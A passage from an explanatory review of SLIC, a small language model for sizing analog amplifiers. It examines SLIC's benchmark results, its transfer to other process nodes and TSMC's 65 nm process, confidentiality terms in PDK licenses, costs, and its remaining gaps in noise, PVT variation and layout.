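To measure how demanding the four targets are, the researchers sampled many designs and counted how many met all of them. On held-out topologies, 2.3 to 3.4 percent did so in the standard set and 0.18 to 0.40 percent in the harder one. Eight such samples per task would solve at most about 24 percent of the standard tasks and 3 percent of the harder ones. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 26.7 percent of the standard held-out tasks, which is close to that 24 percent. SLIC's success on the harder tasks is especially good evidence of skill, because very few of them could be solved by luck.

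The table shows Pass@1 within eight turns on the harder tasks, in percent.

| Model | Training tasks | In-distribution | Held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIC-Greedy | Standard | 36.2 | 32.5 |
| SLIC-Softmax | Standard | 54.3 | 54.4 |
| SLIC-Random | Standard | 57.9 | 53.9 |
| SLIC-Random with dynamic filtering | Standard | 59.9 | 59.4 |
| SLIC-Random, 9 billion parameters | Standard | 62.5 | 58.1 |
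| SLIC-Random | Harder | 58.0 | 50.3 |
| SLIC-Random with gain-first gate | Harder | 63.5 | 56.5 |

Without retraining, SLIC-Random solved 57.9 percent of the harder tasks on familiar circuits and 53.9 percent of those on unfamiliar ones. These scores were 29 and 17 points lower than on the standard tasks, so the gap between familiar and unfamiliar circuits shrank from 16.5 points to 4. For SLIC-Softmax, the gap disappeared. Practice on a circuit seems to help less when the targets are far from those used in training.

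The model did about equally well from valid and invalid starting designs. But the tasks with invalid starting designs tended to have easier targets, so this doesn't mean that repairing a broken amplifier takes no extra effort.

#### The gain-first gate

The gain-first gate withholds credit for the easier specifications until the gain is within 5 percent of its target, not just above 0 dB. If the other three specifications all count as easier, the gate reduces the score of the 6 dB amplifier in the earlier example from 0.77 to (6 / 61.7) / 4 = 0.02.

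When the model trained on the harder tasks, the gate raised its success rate by 5.5 points on in-distribution tasks and 6.2 points on held-out topologies, but the gate had no clear benefit on the standard tasks. Xu and colleagues suggest that gain is more often the main obstacle in the harder tasks, where the starting designs are further below their gain targets.

Training on harder tasks did not help by itself. Without the gate, it produced about the same in-distribution score as training on standard tasks, and a score 3.6 points lower on held-out topologies. Even with the gate, it produced a lower held-out score than training on standard tasks with dynamic filtering, which reached 59.4 percent. An engineer with demanding targets might therefore gain as much from changing the training procedure as from collecting harder tasks.

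### Other technology nodes

Xu and colleagues tested the models trained at 65 nm on five other nodes without retraining, using the PTM for each node. They kept the targets from 65 nm and adjusted the starting sizes to each node's limits. For example, the shortest allowed channel is 85 nm at the 130 nm node, compared with 45 nm at the 65 nm node.

SLIC-Softmax solved 73.3 to 79.8 percent of the in-distribution tasks at the new nodes, compared with 83.5 percent of the same tasks at 65 nm. On held-out topologies it solved 61.9 to 71.0 percent, compared with 72.6 percent at 65 nm. The largest drop was about 11 points, even though neither the model nor the targets had been adapted to the new nodes.

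Earlier reinforcement learning policies transferred less easily. Wang and colleagues allowed their policy 300 more simulations at each new node. *Trust-Region Method with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Analog Design Space Exploration* (2020) describes moving a circuit from 45 to 22 nm. A search from scratch took an average of 50 steps. Starting from the old node's best design reduced the average to 21, but reusing the trained network's weights as well raised it to 29.

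SLIC may transfer better because many relationships in a circuit keep the same direction at every node. A longer transistor tends to have more gain and less bandwidth, even if the amounts differ. *A Self-Calibrating Framework for Analog Circuit Sizing Using LLM-Derived Analytical Equations* (Bujana and Karsilayan, 2026) relies on the same idea. A language model writes equations for a circuit, and each simulation supplies updated transistor properties for calculating the next set of sizes. The equations have to identify which transistors affect each specification and in which direction, but their numerical predictions can be quite inaccurate because the simulator corrects them. The method worked at six nodes from 32 to 180 nm without retraining.

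Bujana and Karsilayan describe another small language model that transfers between manufacturing processes. The model, EasySize, has 8 billion parameters and was trained only on 350 nm data, but it performed well at 180, 45 and 22 nm.

However, the PTM nodes are a fairly easy test. According to nanoHUB's *Nano-CMOS* (2014), the models for nodes from 130 to 32 nm belong to one PTM generation, so they are likely to resemble each other more than they resemble a particular factory's transistors.

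### TSMC's 65 nm process

The test on TSMC's commercial 65 nm PDK is closer to a company's actual work. SLIC-Random was again not retrained. The table shows its success rates (in percent) within eight turns on the same tasks in both processes.

| | 65 nm PTM | TSMC 65 nm | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution tasks | 86.9 | 55.8 | −31.1 |
| Held-out topologies | 70.6 | 49.9 | −20.7 |

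SLIC-Random's performance fell far more when it moved to TSMC's process, at the same nominal node, than SLIC-Softmax's did when it moved between PTM nodes. The nominal node is evidently a poor predictor of how well the model will transfer.

The model trained only by imitation did about as well on TSMC's process as on the PTM. SLIC-Random's lead over it shrank from 60.6 to about 29 points on in-distribution tasks, and from 50.7 to about 29 on held-out topologies. Most of the drop in performance therefore came from tasks that the model could solve only after reinforcement learning. Performance may carry over to a new process more easily on tasks that need only minor adjustments, where the imitation model does best.

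The researchers suggest that the problem comes partly from reusing the PTM targets. The PTM simplifies effects found in a real process, so the same topology may offer different trade-offs on TSMC's process, and four targets that a PTM design can meet together may be harder to meet together there.

Other work makes this plausible. *ReLay* (2026) moved circuit layouts between process design kits while keeping every transistor at its drawn size. On 77 circuits, redrawing the layout changed the measured outputs by a median of 3.9 percent, and changing the process alone had nearly ten times that effect. SLIC can adjust the sizes to compensate, but its tolerance is only 5 percent.

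Small differences matter most when few designs can reach the targets. In an example from *EasySize* (2025), based on 671 simulations of an amplifier, designs could reach a higher bandwidth fairly easily, but only a few reached the highest gains. If only 2 or 3 percent of sampled designs meet a task's targets under the PTM, a modest change in the transistors could leave none that do.

The allowed transistor sizes also changed in the TSMC test. The minimum length was 60 nanometers and the minimum width 120, compared with 45 for both under the PTM, and the maximum length was 20 micrometers instead of 100. In the current-mirror run, the sink transistors started with a width of 58.7 nanometers, which is below the TSMC minimum. Some PTM targets may depend on transistors that TSMC's process doesn't allow.

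The researchers also switched simulators, from ngspice to the commercial program Spectre. The change probably matters little, since the two should give similar results for the same transistor models.

### Impossible targets or lost skill

The published results don't show how much of the drop comes from impossible targets and how much from skills that failed to transfer. If impossible targets caused the entire drop, SLIC-Random would still solve feasible tasks at its PTM rate. The feasible share of in-distribution tasks would then be 55.8 / 86.9, or 64 percent, and the other 36 percent would be impossible on TSMC's process. The same calculation for held-out topologies gives 29 percent impossible.

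Shares this large are possible, but the results at the other PTM nodes, which also reused the 65 nm targets, are some evidence against them. SLIC-Softmax solved at least 73 percent of the in-distribution tasks at each of those nodes, so at most 27 percent can have been impossible at any of them. However, TSMC's process could differ from the 65 nm PTM in ways that the other PTM nodes do not.

One way to find out would be to run a conventional optimizer such as TuRBO on the tasks SLIC failed, with thousands of simulations per task on TSMC's process. Any design that met the targets would prove that its task was feasible and that SLIC had missed a solution. Such a search can run entirely on a company's own computers. *Towards Reliable AI-Assisted Analog Design* (2026) used a local optimizer when moving a data converter to TSMC's 65 nm process, because the manufacturer's files could not be shared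 with its language model. The same restriction would prevent researchers from giving SLIC's failed tasks to GPT-6-Astra.

A failed search would be weaker evidence, since the optimizer might have missed a solution. *AnalogPortBench* (Rajabi, Moussa and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using tasks with known answers. Its 54 tasks involve moving circuits from an older process to SKY130, the public process design kit. Fifty have a known design that meets every requirement. The researchers made the other four impossible by setting a target just beyond a physical limit. In one case, two current sources needed some voltage near each end of a 1.2-volt supply, so they could match over a range of at most 1.05 volts, but the task required 1.06.

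Keeping every transistor's width and length the same solved only two of the 54 tasks, which confirms that changing processes usually requires new sizes. With up to three attempts and simulator feedback, the large models Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol solved only 52 and 56 percent of the feasible tasks, respectively. These scores aren't comparable with SLIC's, because the circuits and rules were different and the large models could change the topology. In one task, the lower supply voltage wasn't enough for a stack of five transistors, and Opus replaced the circuit with a different kind of amplifier. SLIC can't change the topology, so it can't meet a target that requires a different one.

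In 12 attempts at impossible tasks, Opus correctly identified the task as impossible 10 or 11 times, depending on its reasoning setting, while GPT-6.1-sol did so only once or twice. SLIC's output format has no way to report an impossible target. The model keeps changing sizes until it runs out of turns, so an engineer can't tell from a failed attempt whether to try again or relax the specifications.

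A more direct test of SLIC would use new targets generated on TSMC's process. The researchers could base these targets on results already reached in simulation, as they did for the training examples. They would also need to check that sampled designs met the new targets about as often as under the PTM, because otherwise the new tasks might be easier. If SLIC-Random then solved about 87 percent of the in-distribution tasks, the old targets would have been the main problem. If it still solved only about 56 percent, the skill would have failed to transfer.

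Retraining a model on TSMC's process would also help show whether the tasks that the transferred model failed were feasible, since any task the retrained model solved must have been. In Zewe's announcement, lead author Yan Xu says engineers can train a model on their own confidential data, but the published TSMC scores come from models trained only on public data. A retrained model might do considerably better, and a company could try a short training run on a few of its own circuits before committing to a full one.

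## What SLIC would change in a company's chip design

In MIT's announcement, Zewe presents SLIC as a way to design analog chips faster and more cheaply without exposing confidential data. Of these claims, the privacy claim has the best support. The cost savings are small at the scale of the published tests, and no one has published a measurement of how much time SLIC saves an engineer.

### What a manufacturer's agreement forbids

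Xu and colleagues write that sending process design kits to an outside language model is prohibited in most commercial and national-security settings. They cite other papers on circuit design with language models, but the contracts are better evidence. HRL Laboratories, a California company that manufactures chips for customers, publishes its standard terms.

Under HRL Laboratories' *Commercial Foundry Services Non-Disclosure Agreement* (2025), all information from the PDK is confidential, even if it isn't marked as such. A customer may use it only for HRL's manufacturing services, and may share it with its directors, officers, employees and advisers only if they need it and have a duty to keep it secret. The obligation of secrecy never expires, and the customer is liable for anything these people leak.

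HRL Laboratories' *Commercial Foundry Services Process Design Kit End User License Agreement* (2024), which covers a kit for gallium nitride chips, bars customers from disclosing the kit to third parties without HRL's written consent. An engineer who pasted the kit's device models into a hosted chatbot without that consent would probably breach the license, even if the provider kept the data safe. Zewe's announcement mentions a different risk, that hosted models could expose data to malicious users.

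SLIC may leak confidential PDK information even if the PDK files are kept out of the conversation. Its input lists the size, voltages, current and transconductance of individual transistors, and each transistor's entry is one data point about how the manufacturer's transistors behave. An eight-turn attempt on a 20-transistor amplifier could reveal up to 160 such points. Thousands of attempts might reveal enough to build a rough copy of the device model. Whether simulation results count as PDK information depends on the contract, but a cautious company would assume they do.

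Other manufacturers' terms may differ from HRL's, and not every agreement prohibits using outside computers. Under Stony Brook University's *Using Process Design Kits (PDKs) in Research*, researchers may be able to store a proprietary kit in the cloud, depending on the license, export controls and any conditions set by the research sponsor. The university wants to review each case first. Muse Semiconductor's *TSMC UNIVERSITY FINFET PROGRAM* requires universities to sign a three-way non-disclosure agreement for TSMC's 16 nm and 7 nm kits.

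### What a local model solves

A company that runs both the model and the simulator on its own computers doesn't have to disclose anything to a model provider. Xu and colleagues tested SLIC this way on TSMC's process, and it solved about half of the tasks on both familiar and held-out topologies.

Lead author Yan Xu suggests that companies train on their own confidential data, but training on a manufacturer's confidential kit may require the manufacturer's permission. HRL's license also forbids customers to create a "derivative work" from any part of the kit or to incorporate it into other software. When the license ends, they must destroy the kit and all related confidential information. The license doesn't mention machine learning, so it's unclear whether a model trained on the kit's simulation results would be a derivative work, or whether the company would have to delete it. A model trained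 only on public PTM data avoids this problem but does worse on a real process.

Export controls can also apply when the model runs locally. Stony Brook University warns that some kits need a license or other authorization before certain foreign nationals may see them, even within the United States. Taking such a kit abroad also requires a review, so an engineer who stores one on the laptop that runs SLIC would need that review before taking the laptop to a meeting in another country.

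A hosted model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, produced the examples for SLIC's imitation stage. This exposed no secrets, because the only circuits sent to it were adapted from a public dataset and simulated with the PTM. A company that repeated this stage with its own circuits would have to run the teacher model in-house or get permission to send the data out. Alternatively, it could use public data for imitation and confidential data only for reinforcement learning, which needs a simulator but no teacher model.

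### Other ways to keep data private

A company could also keep its work private by running a large model with open weights, such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on its own servers. If each of that model's 763 billion parameters takes four bits, the weights occupy about 382 gigabytes. The eight H100 processors that Xu and colleagues used for SLIC's imitation stage have 640 gigabytes of memory together, enough to hold the weights and some working data. Many chip companies could afford such a machine, and the large model could also help with programming and documents.

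For amplifier sizing, though, DeepSeek solved fewer than half as many tasks as SLIC. This comparison matters more than the one with GPT-6-Astra to a company with strict confidentiality rules, because the company can't download GPT-6-Astra's weights. A company could also use SLIC's method to train a larger open-weight model, but this would take more computation, and the results are unknown.

General-purpose models for local use are also improving. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026) describes a model that uses about 3 billion of its roughly 26 billion parameters for each token. At four bits per parameter, its weights would take 13 gigabytes. The model came out ten days after the SLIC paper, too late for Xu and colleagues to include it. Since SLIC worked much better with Qwen3.5 than with older models, a newer starting model might improve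 the results again.

The remaining option is a contract in which the cloud provider can promise to delete a customer's data, to process it on separate machines and not to train on it. But under HRL's license, such a promise doesn't replace HRL's consent. A large chip company may be able to negotiate that consent, while a small one may find it easier to keep the work in-house.

Researchers already use closed models with commercial design software. *TACS-RF* (Nagulu, 2026) describes an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 that directly operated industry-standard simulation and layout tools. With human involvement, it designed the parts of a 240–251 GHz transmitter for a 90 nm process. Confidentiality therefore doesn't keep frontier models out of all chip design, although the terms for one university project may not apply to a company's products.

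### The cost of an attempt

Xu and colleagues paid about $227 to test DeepSeek three times on each of the 1,080 tasks and about $276 to test GPT-6-Astra once. The other figures in the table follow from these costs and the published success rates.

| | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GPT-6-Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Total bill | $227 | $276 |
| Attempts | 3,240 | 1,080 |
| Cost per attempt | 7 cents | 26 cents |
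| Successful attempts | about 1,165 | about 968 |
| Cost per successful attempt | 19 cents | 29 cents |

An attempt with Astra costs more than three times as much, but the cost per successful design is only about 50 percent higher because Astra rarely fails. A company that sized a thousand amplifiers a year with Astra would pay a few hundred dollars, which is negligible next to an engineer's salary.

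Training a small model costs more than that at first. SLIC's main reinforcement learning run used two B200 processors for 39 hours, which would cost $390 at an assumed rental price of $5 per processor-hour. The 1,568 DeepSeek episodes used to produce the imitation examples would add about $110 if each cost as much as a test attempt. The total of $500 would pay for almost 2,000 attempts with Astra, nearly twice as many as in the entire test. This estimate excludes the imitation stage's hardware, unsuccessful training runs and the staff who prepare the circuits. Staff would probably be the largest expense.

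Simulator licenses could add to the cost. SLIC's main training used a free simulator, but a company training on its own process may need a commercial one such as Spectre. Training involves up to 410,000 simulations in 39 hours, or about 2.9 per second. To keep that pace, a company would have to run about 29 simulations at once if each took ten seconds, or about 266 if each took 91 seconds, as in AutoCkt's test with layout effects. A company without enough licenses for that would have to train for longer, and its engineers need the same licenses for their own work.

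The case for a small model gets stronger with heavier use. Xu and colleagues imagine many agents working on different parts of a chip at once. Longer tasks also cost far more than sizing one amplifier. In *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench*, an attempt at a complete circuit cost about $32 with Claude Fable 5, so a thousand attempts would cost about $32,000. SLIC can't yet do those tasks, so it can't replace that spending.

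### Running on a laptop

Zewe's claim that the model can run on a laptop is plausible. At the usual two bytes per parameter, its 4 billion parameters take 8 gigabytes of memory, plus some for the text the model is working on. Many laptops have that much. To train it, though, Xu and colleagues used 32 ordinary processor cores and 400 gigabytes of memory in addition to the two B200 processors.

The SLIC paper reports no speed on a laptop, but a rough estimate is possible. To write one token, a model of this kind has to read nearly all its parameters from memory, so

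tokens per second ≈ memory bandwidth / size of the model

With an assumed bandwidth of 100 gigabytes per second, the 8-gigabyte model writes at most about 12 tokens per second. A reply of 2,048 tokens, the maximum in training, would take almost three minutes, though many replies are probably shorter. SLIC-Random's successful attempts on familiar circuits average 2.87 turns, so an average one would take up to about eight minutes, plus the time for simulations.

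Storing each parameter in four bits would make the model a quarter of the size and up to four times as fast, which could cut the eight minutes to two. But this compression slightly changes the parameters, which could lower the success rate. Xu and colleagues don't report results for a compressed model.

These speeds would be enough for an engineer working on one circuit at a time. A team running hundreds of attempts would be better off with a shared server, which can process many of them together.

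### Faster sizing and the rest of the schedule

Zewe writes that SLIC could let engineers build prototypes faster and explore more designs. Xu and colleagues measured success within a given number of turns, not working time, and did not have engineers attempt the same tasks. They also do not estimate how much of a design project is spent on sizing. That share limits how much time any sizing tool can save.

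If sizing takes a share s of the total time and a tool makes it k times as fast, the project takes

1 − s + s / k

of its original time. Suppose a tool makes sizing ten times as fast. If sizing takes half of the project, the new total is 0.5 + 0.05, or 55 percent of the original time. If it takes a fifth, the total is still 82 percent. Even instant sizing could never remove more than that fifth. Engineers would also spend some of the time saved on checking the model's designs.

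Vendors claim much larger savings for their own products. The Tom's Hardware article *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times* reports the company's claim that its software shortens chip design from months to days. That claim covers chip design in general, so it gives little indication of how long it takes to size an amplifier.

SLIC could have a larger effect if faster sizing changes how engineers choose a topology. An engineer who needs several days to size an amplifier can try only a few topologies, but could compare dozens if sizing took minutes. However, a failed sizing attempt doesn't prove that a topology can't meet the targets, so the engineer could discard a good one by mistake.

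### Choosing a topology

SLIC can't propose new topologies, but the model in *AUTOCIRCUIT-RL* can. Vijayaraghavan, Shi and colleagues (2025) first taught it to follow written design constraints, then improved it through reinforcement learning, using reward models to score its output.

The two methods would fit together well, since SLIC takes as input the kind of unsized circuit that the other method produces. They also share an author, Xin Zhang of IBM. But SLIC has been strongest on familiar circuits, and a program that generates new topologies would mostly give it unfamiliar ones.

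### Noise and mismatch

SLIC's four specifications leave out noise, the random fluctuations that every circuit adds to its signal. They also leave out mismatch, the slight manufacturing differences between transistors that should be identical. Mismatch can make an amplifier produce an output even when its two inputs are equal. Engineers call the input voltage that cancels this error the offset.

Larger transistors reduce both problems. By a standard rule of thumb, the typical difference in threshold voltage between two matched transistors is proportional to

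1 / √(W × L)

and the power of their low-frequency noise is proportional to 1 / (W × L).

The folded-cascode run shows what can happen when the score ignores these properties. After turn 2, each input transistor was 20.8 micrometers wide and 1 micrometer long. The model shortened these transistors twice to gain bandwidth, and they ended at about 22.9 by 0.15 micrometers. Their gate area fell from 20.8 to 3.4 square micrometers, a factor of six. By the rule, the smaller pair should have about 2.5 times as much threshold mismatch and six times as much low-frequency noise power. The design met all four targets, but an engineer who needed a precise amplifier might have to reject it.

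Xu and colleagues list noise and offset as goals for future versions. Noise results are already available for other systems, including TACS-RF, whose transmitter has a simulated phase noise of −80 to −88 dBc/Hz at 1 MHz from its main frequency. Phase noise measures how unsteady an oscillator's timing is. Adding noise to SLIC's score should be fairly simple, because a SPICE simulator can calculate it. Offset is harder to simulate because it requires many runs with random differences between transistors. The formula above could approximate offset during training with little computation.

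### Variation in process, voltage and temperature

SLIC's tests simulate each design under a single set of conditions. The bonus for exceeding the targets encourages some safety margin, but Xu and colleagues did not check whether the final designs still work when process, voltage and temperature (PVT) vary.

Three values each for process, voltage and temperature make 27 combinations. Testing every candidate under all of them would increase SLIC's training from up to 410,000 simulations to as many as 11 million, and a full eight-turn attempt would take 216 simulations instead of 8. Sizing the circuit under normal conditions first, then testing only the successful designs under the other 26 combinations, would require fewer simulations.

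Long's AnalogScout already handles process, voltage and temperature (PVT) variation without running every simulation. Xu and colleagues cite AnaCraft, a 2026 reinforcement learning method for PVT-tolerant sizing. A future version of SLIC would need tests showing that it is still fast when a design must work under many conditions, and AnaCraft would be a useful comparison.

### Layout

Electronics Online's *Designing smarter circuits with intelligent tools* (2026) describes a model from POSTECH, a South Korean university, that does parts of the layout work. The researchers cut real layouts into small patches, hid part of each one and trained the model to fill it in. This produced about 320,000 training samples from six sets of layouts, which helped with the shortage of public data.

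The researchers then adapted the model to five tasks, such as routing metal wires and placing the contacts between layers. In their tests, 96.6 percent of the layouts passed two standard checks. One confirms that the shapes follow the manufacturer's rules, and the other confirms that the drawn connections match the circuit. Neither measures performance, so a layout can pass both and still make the amplifier miss its targets.

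Complete designs are much harder. In IC-Atlas, Wong simulated the designs with the resistance and capacitance of their layouts included, and only about a third of the analog submissions qualified. Agents had trouble repairing faults that the tools had diagnosed and keeping working designs they had found. A sizing tool used before layout can't prevent these failures, but a fast one would be valuable after layout, when engineers often have to resize the circuit repeatedly.

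Several companies and universities are working on analog layout. *ICLayout-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can adapt layouts to different circuits, manufacturing processes and design tools, and *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026) is another open benchmark for such agents. The start-up NovaSilicon reports an average score of 0.8154 for its own layout agent and 0.7483 for GPT-6 Astra, according to 机器之心's *自研Agent两场实测均分超过GPT-6，NovaSilicon首提CDK，Fabless之后是Designless？* (2026).

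NovaSilicon's customers supply the specifications, and its engineers use its agents to produce the finished layout. The company says its analog system also covers topology selection and sizing. This would save a customer more work than SLIC could, but unlike with SLIC, the customer would have to trust another company with its plans.

Automation has gone furthest for some radio-frequency chips. *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* (Toohey, 2026) describes a Princeton system that designs them without human templates. It produces a manufacturable layout in about six minutes, according to *普林斯頓大學用 AI 設計射頻晶片，數月流程壓縮至 6 分鐘* (TechNews, 2026), while the usual process can take months. Radio circuits are a different problem, so the comparison with SLIC is loose, but it suggests that a tool covering several steps can save far more time than one that only handles sizing.

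### Measurement on silicon

The last test of a design is to manufacture the chip and measure it. Factories can take months to deliver a chip, and faster sizing doesn't shorten that wait. A good simulation reduces the risk of needing a second manufacturing run.

All of SLIC's published results come from simulations without layout. In simulations that included its layout and antenna, the TACS-RF transmitter sent out 3.2 to 4.3 milliwatts while using 361 milliwatts. A manufactured chip could still perform differently from any of these simulations.

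Xu and colleagues write that SLIC's designs should still go through expert review and normal verification, because a real product has reliability, manufacturing and safety requirements that their simulations don't cover. A company would therefore start by using SLIC as a tool for its analog engineers, who would still choose the topology, set the targets and decide whether a design is ready to manufacture.

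### Funding and plans

Analog Devices was SLIC's main funder and employs two of the paper's nine authors. Three others work at IBM Research and four are at MIT. Additional money came from a Cadence fellowship at MIT and an endowment fund connected to the chip company MACOM. Cadence also makes the simulator used in the TSMC test.

Analog Devices designs the kind of chips SLIC is meant to help with. Its involvement suggests that the confidentiality problem is real for the industry, but also gives the company an interest in a good result. The paper does report unfavorable findings, including GPT-6-Astra's higher scores and the large drop on TSMC's process. It doesn't describe any use of SLIC on Analog Devices' own products.

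Xu and colleagues want to extend SLIC to voltage regulators, low-noise amplifiers and power amplifiers. In the longer term, they plan to build a set of small, specialized models. Some would explore topologies or size individual blocks, while others would verify designs, adjust them for layout or divide a system's requirements among its blocks. A company could then retrain one model without changing the others.

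The agents in such a team would need to be very reliable. If a system has five blocks and each agent succeeds 87.1 percent of the time, all five succeed on the first attempt 50 percent of the time, assuming their failures are independent. At SLIC-Random's 70.6 percent success rate on held-out topologies, the chance is 18 percent. The simulator can identify failed blocks, so the agents could try again, but they fail some tasks repeatedly. The agent that divides up the requirements could also assign a block a target it can't reach. Xu and colleagues expect difficulties with coordination and with keeping the agents' information about the design consistent.

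### Reception

NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, accepted the SLIC paper for its 2026 meeting. The reviewers judged the work worth presenting, but they don't normally repeat the experiments.

Early coverage has mostly repeated MIT's account. Faisal (2026), in *MIT Builds a Laptop-Sized AI That Designs Analog Chips*, treats the 49.9 percent success rate on TSMC's process as a sign that SLIC works in real manufacturing environments, but does not mention that the same model scored 70.6 percent with the PTM. Faisal also omits the cost of training when writing that small teams could get frontier-level help without a data center bill. The article quotes Yan Xu but no engineer from outside the project.

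No one appears to have published an independent replication by early December 2026, less than a month after the paper came out. Outside researchers should be able to repeat most of the work, since the benchmark, the PTM, ngspice and the Qwen starting model are publicly available. They would need access to the confidential kit to repeat the TSMC test.
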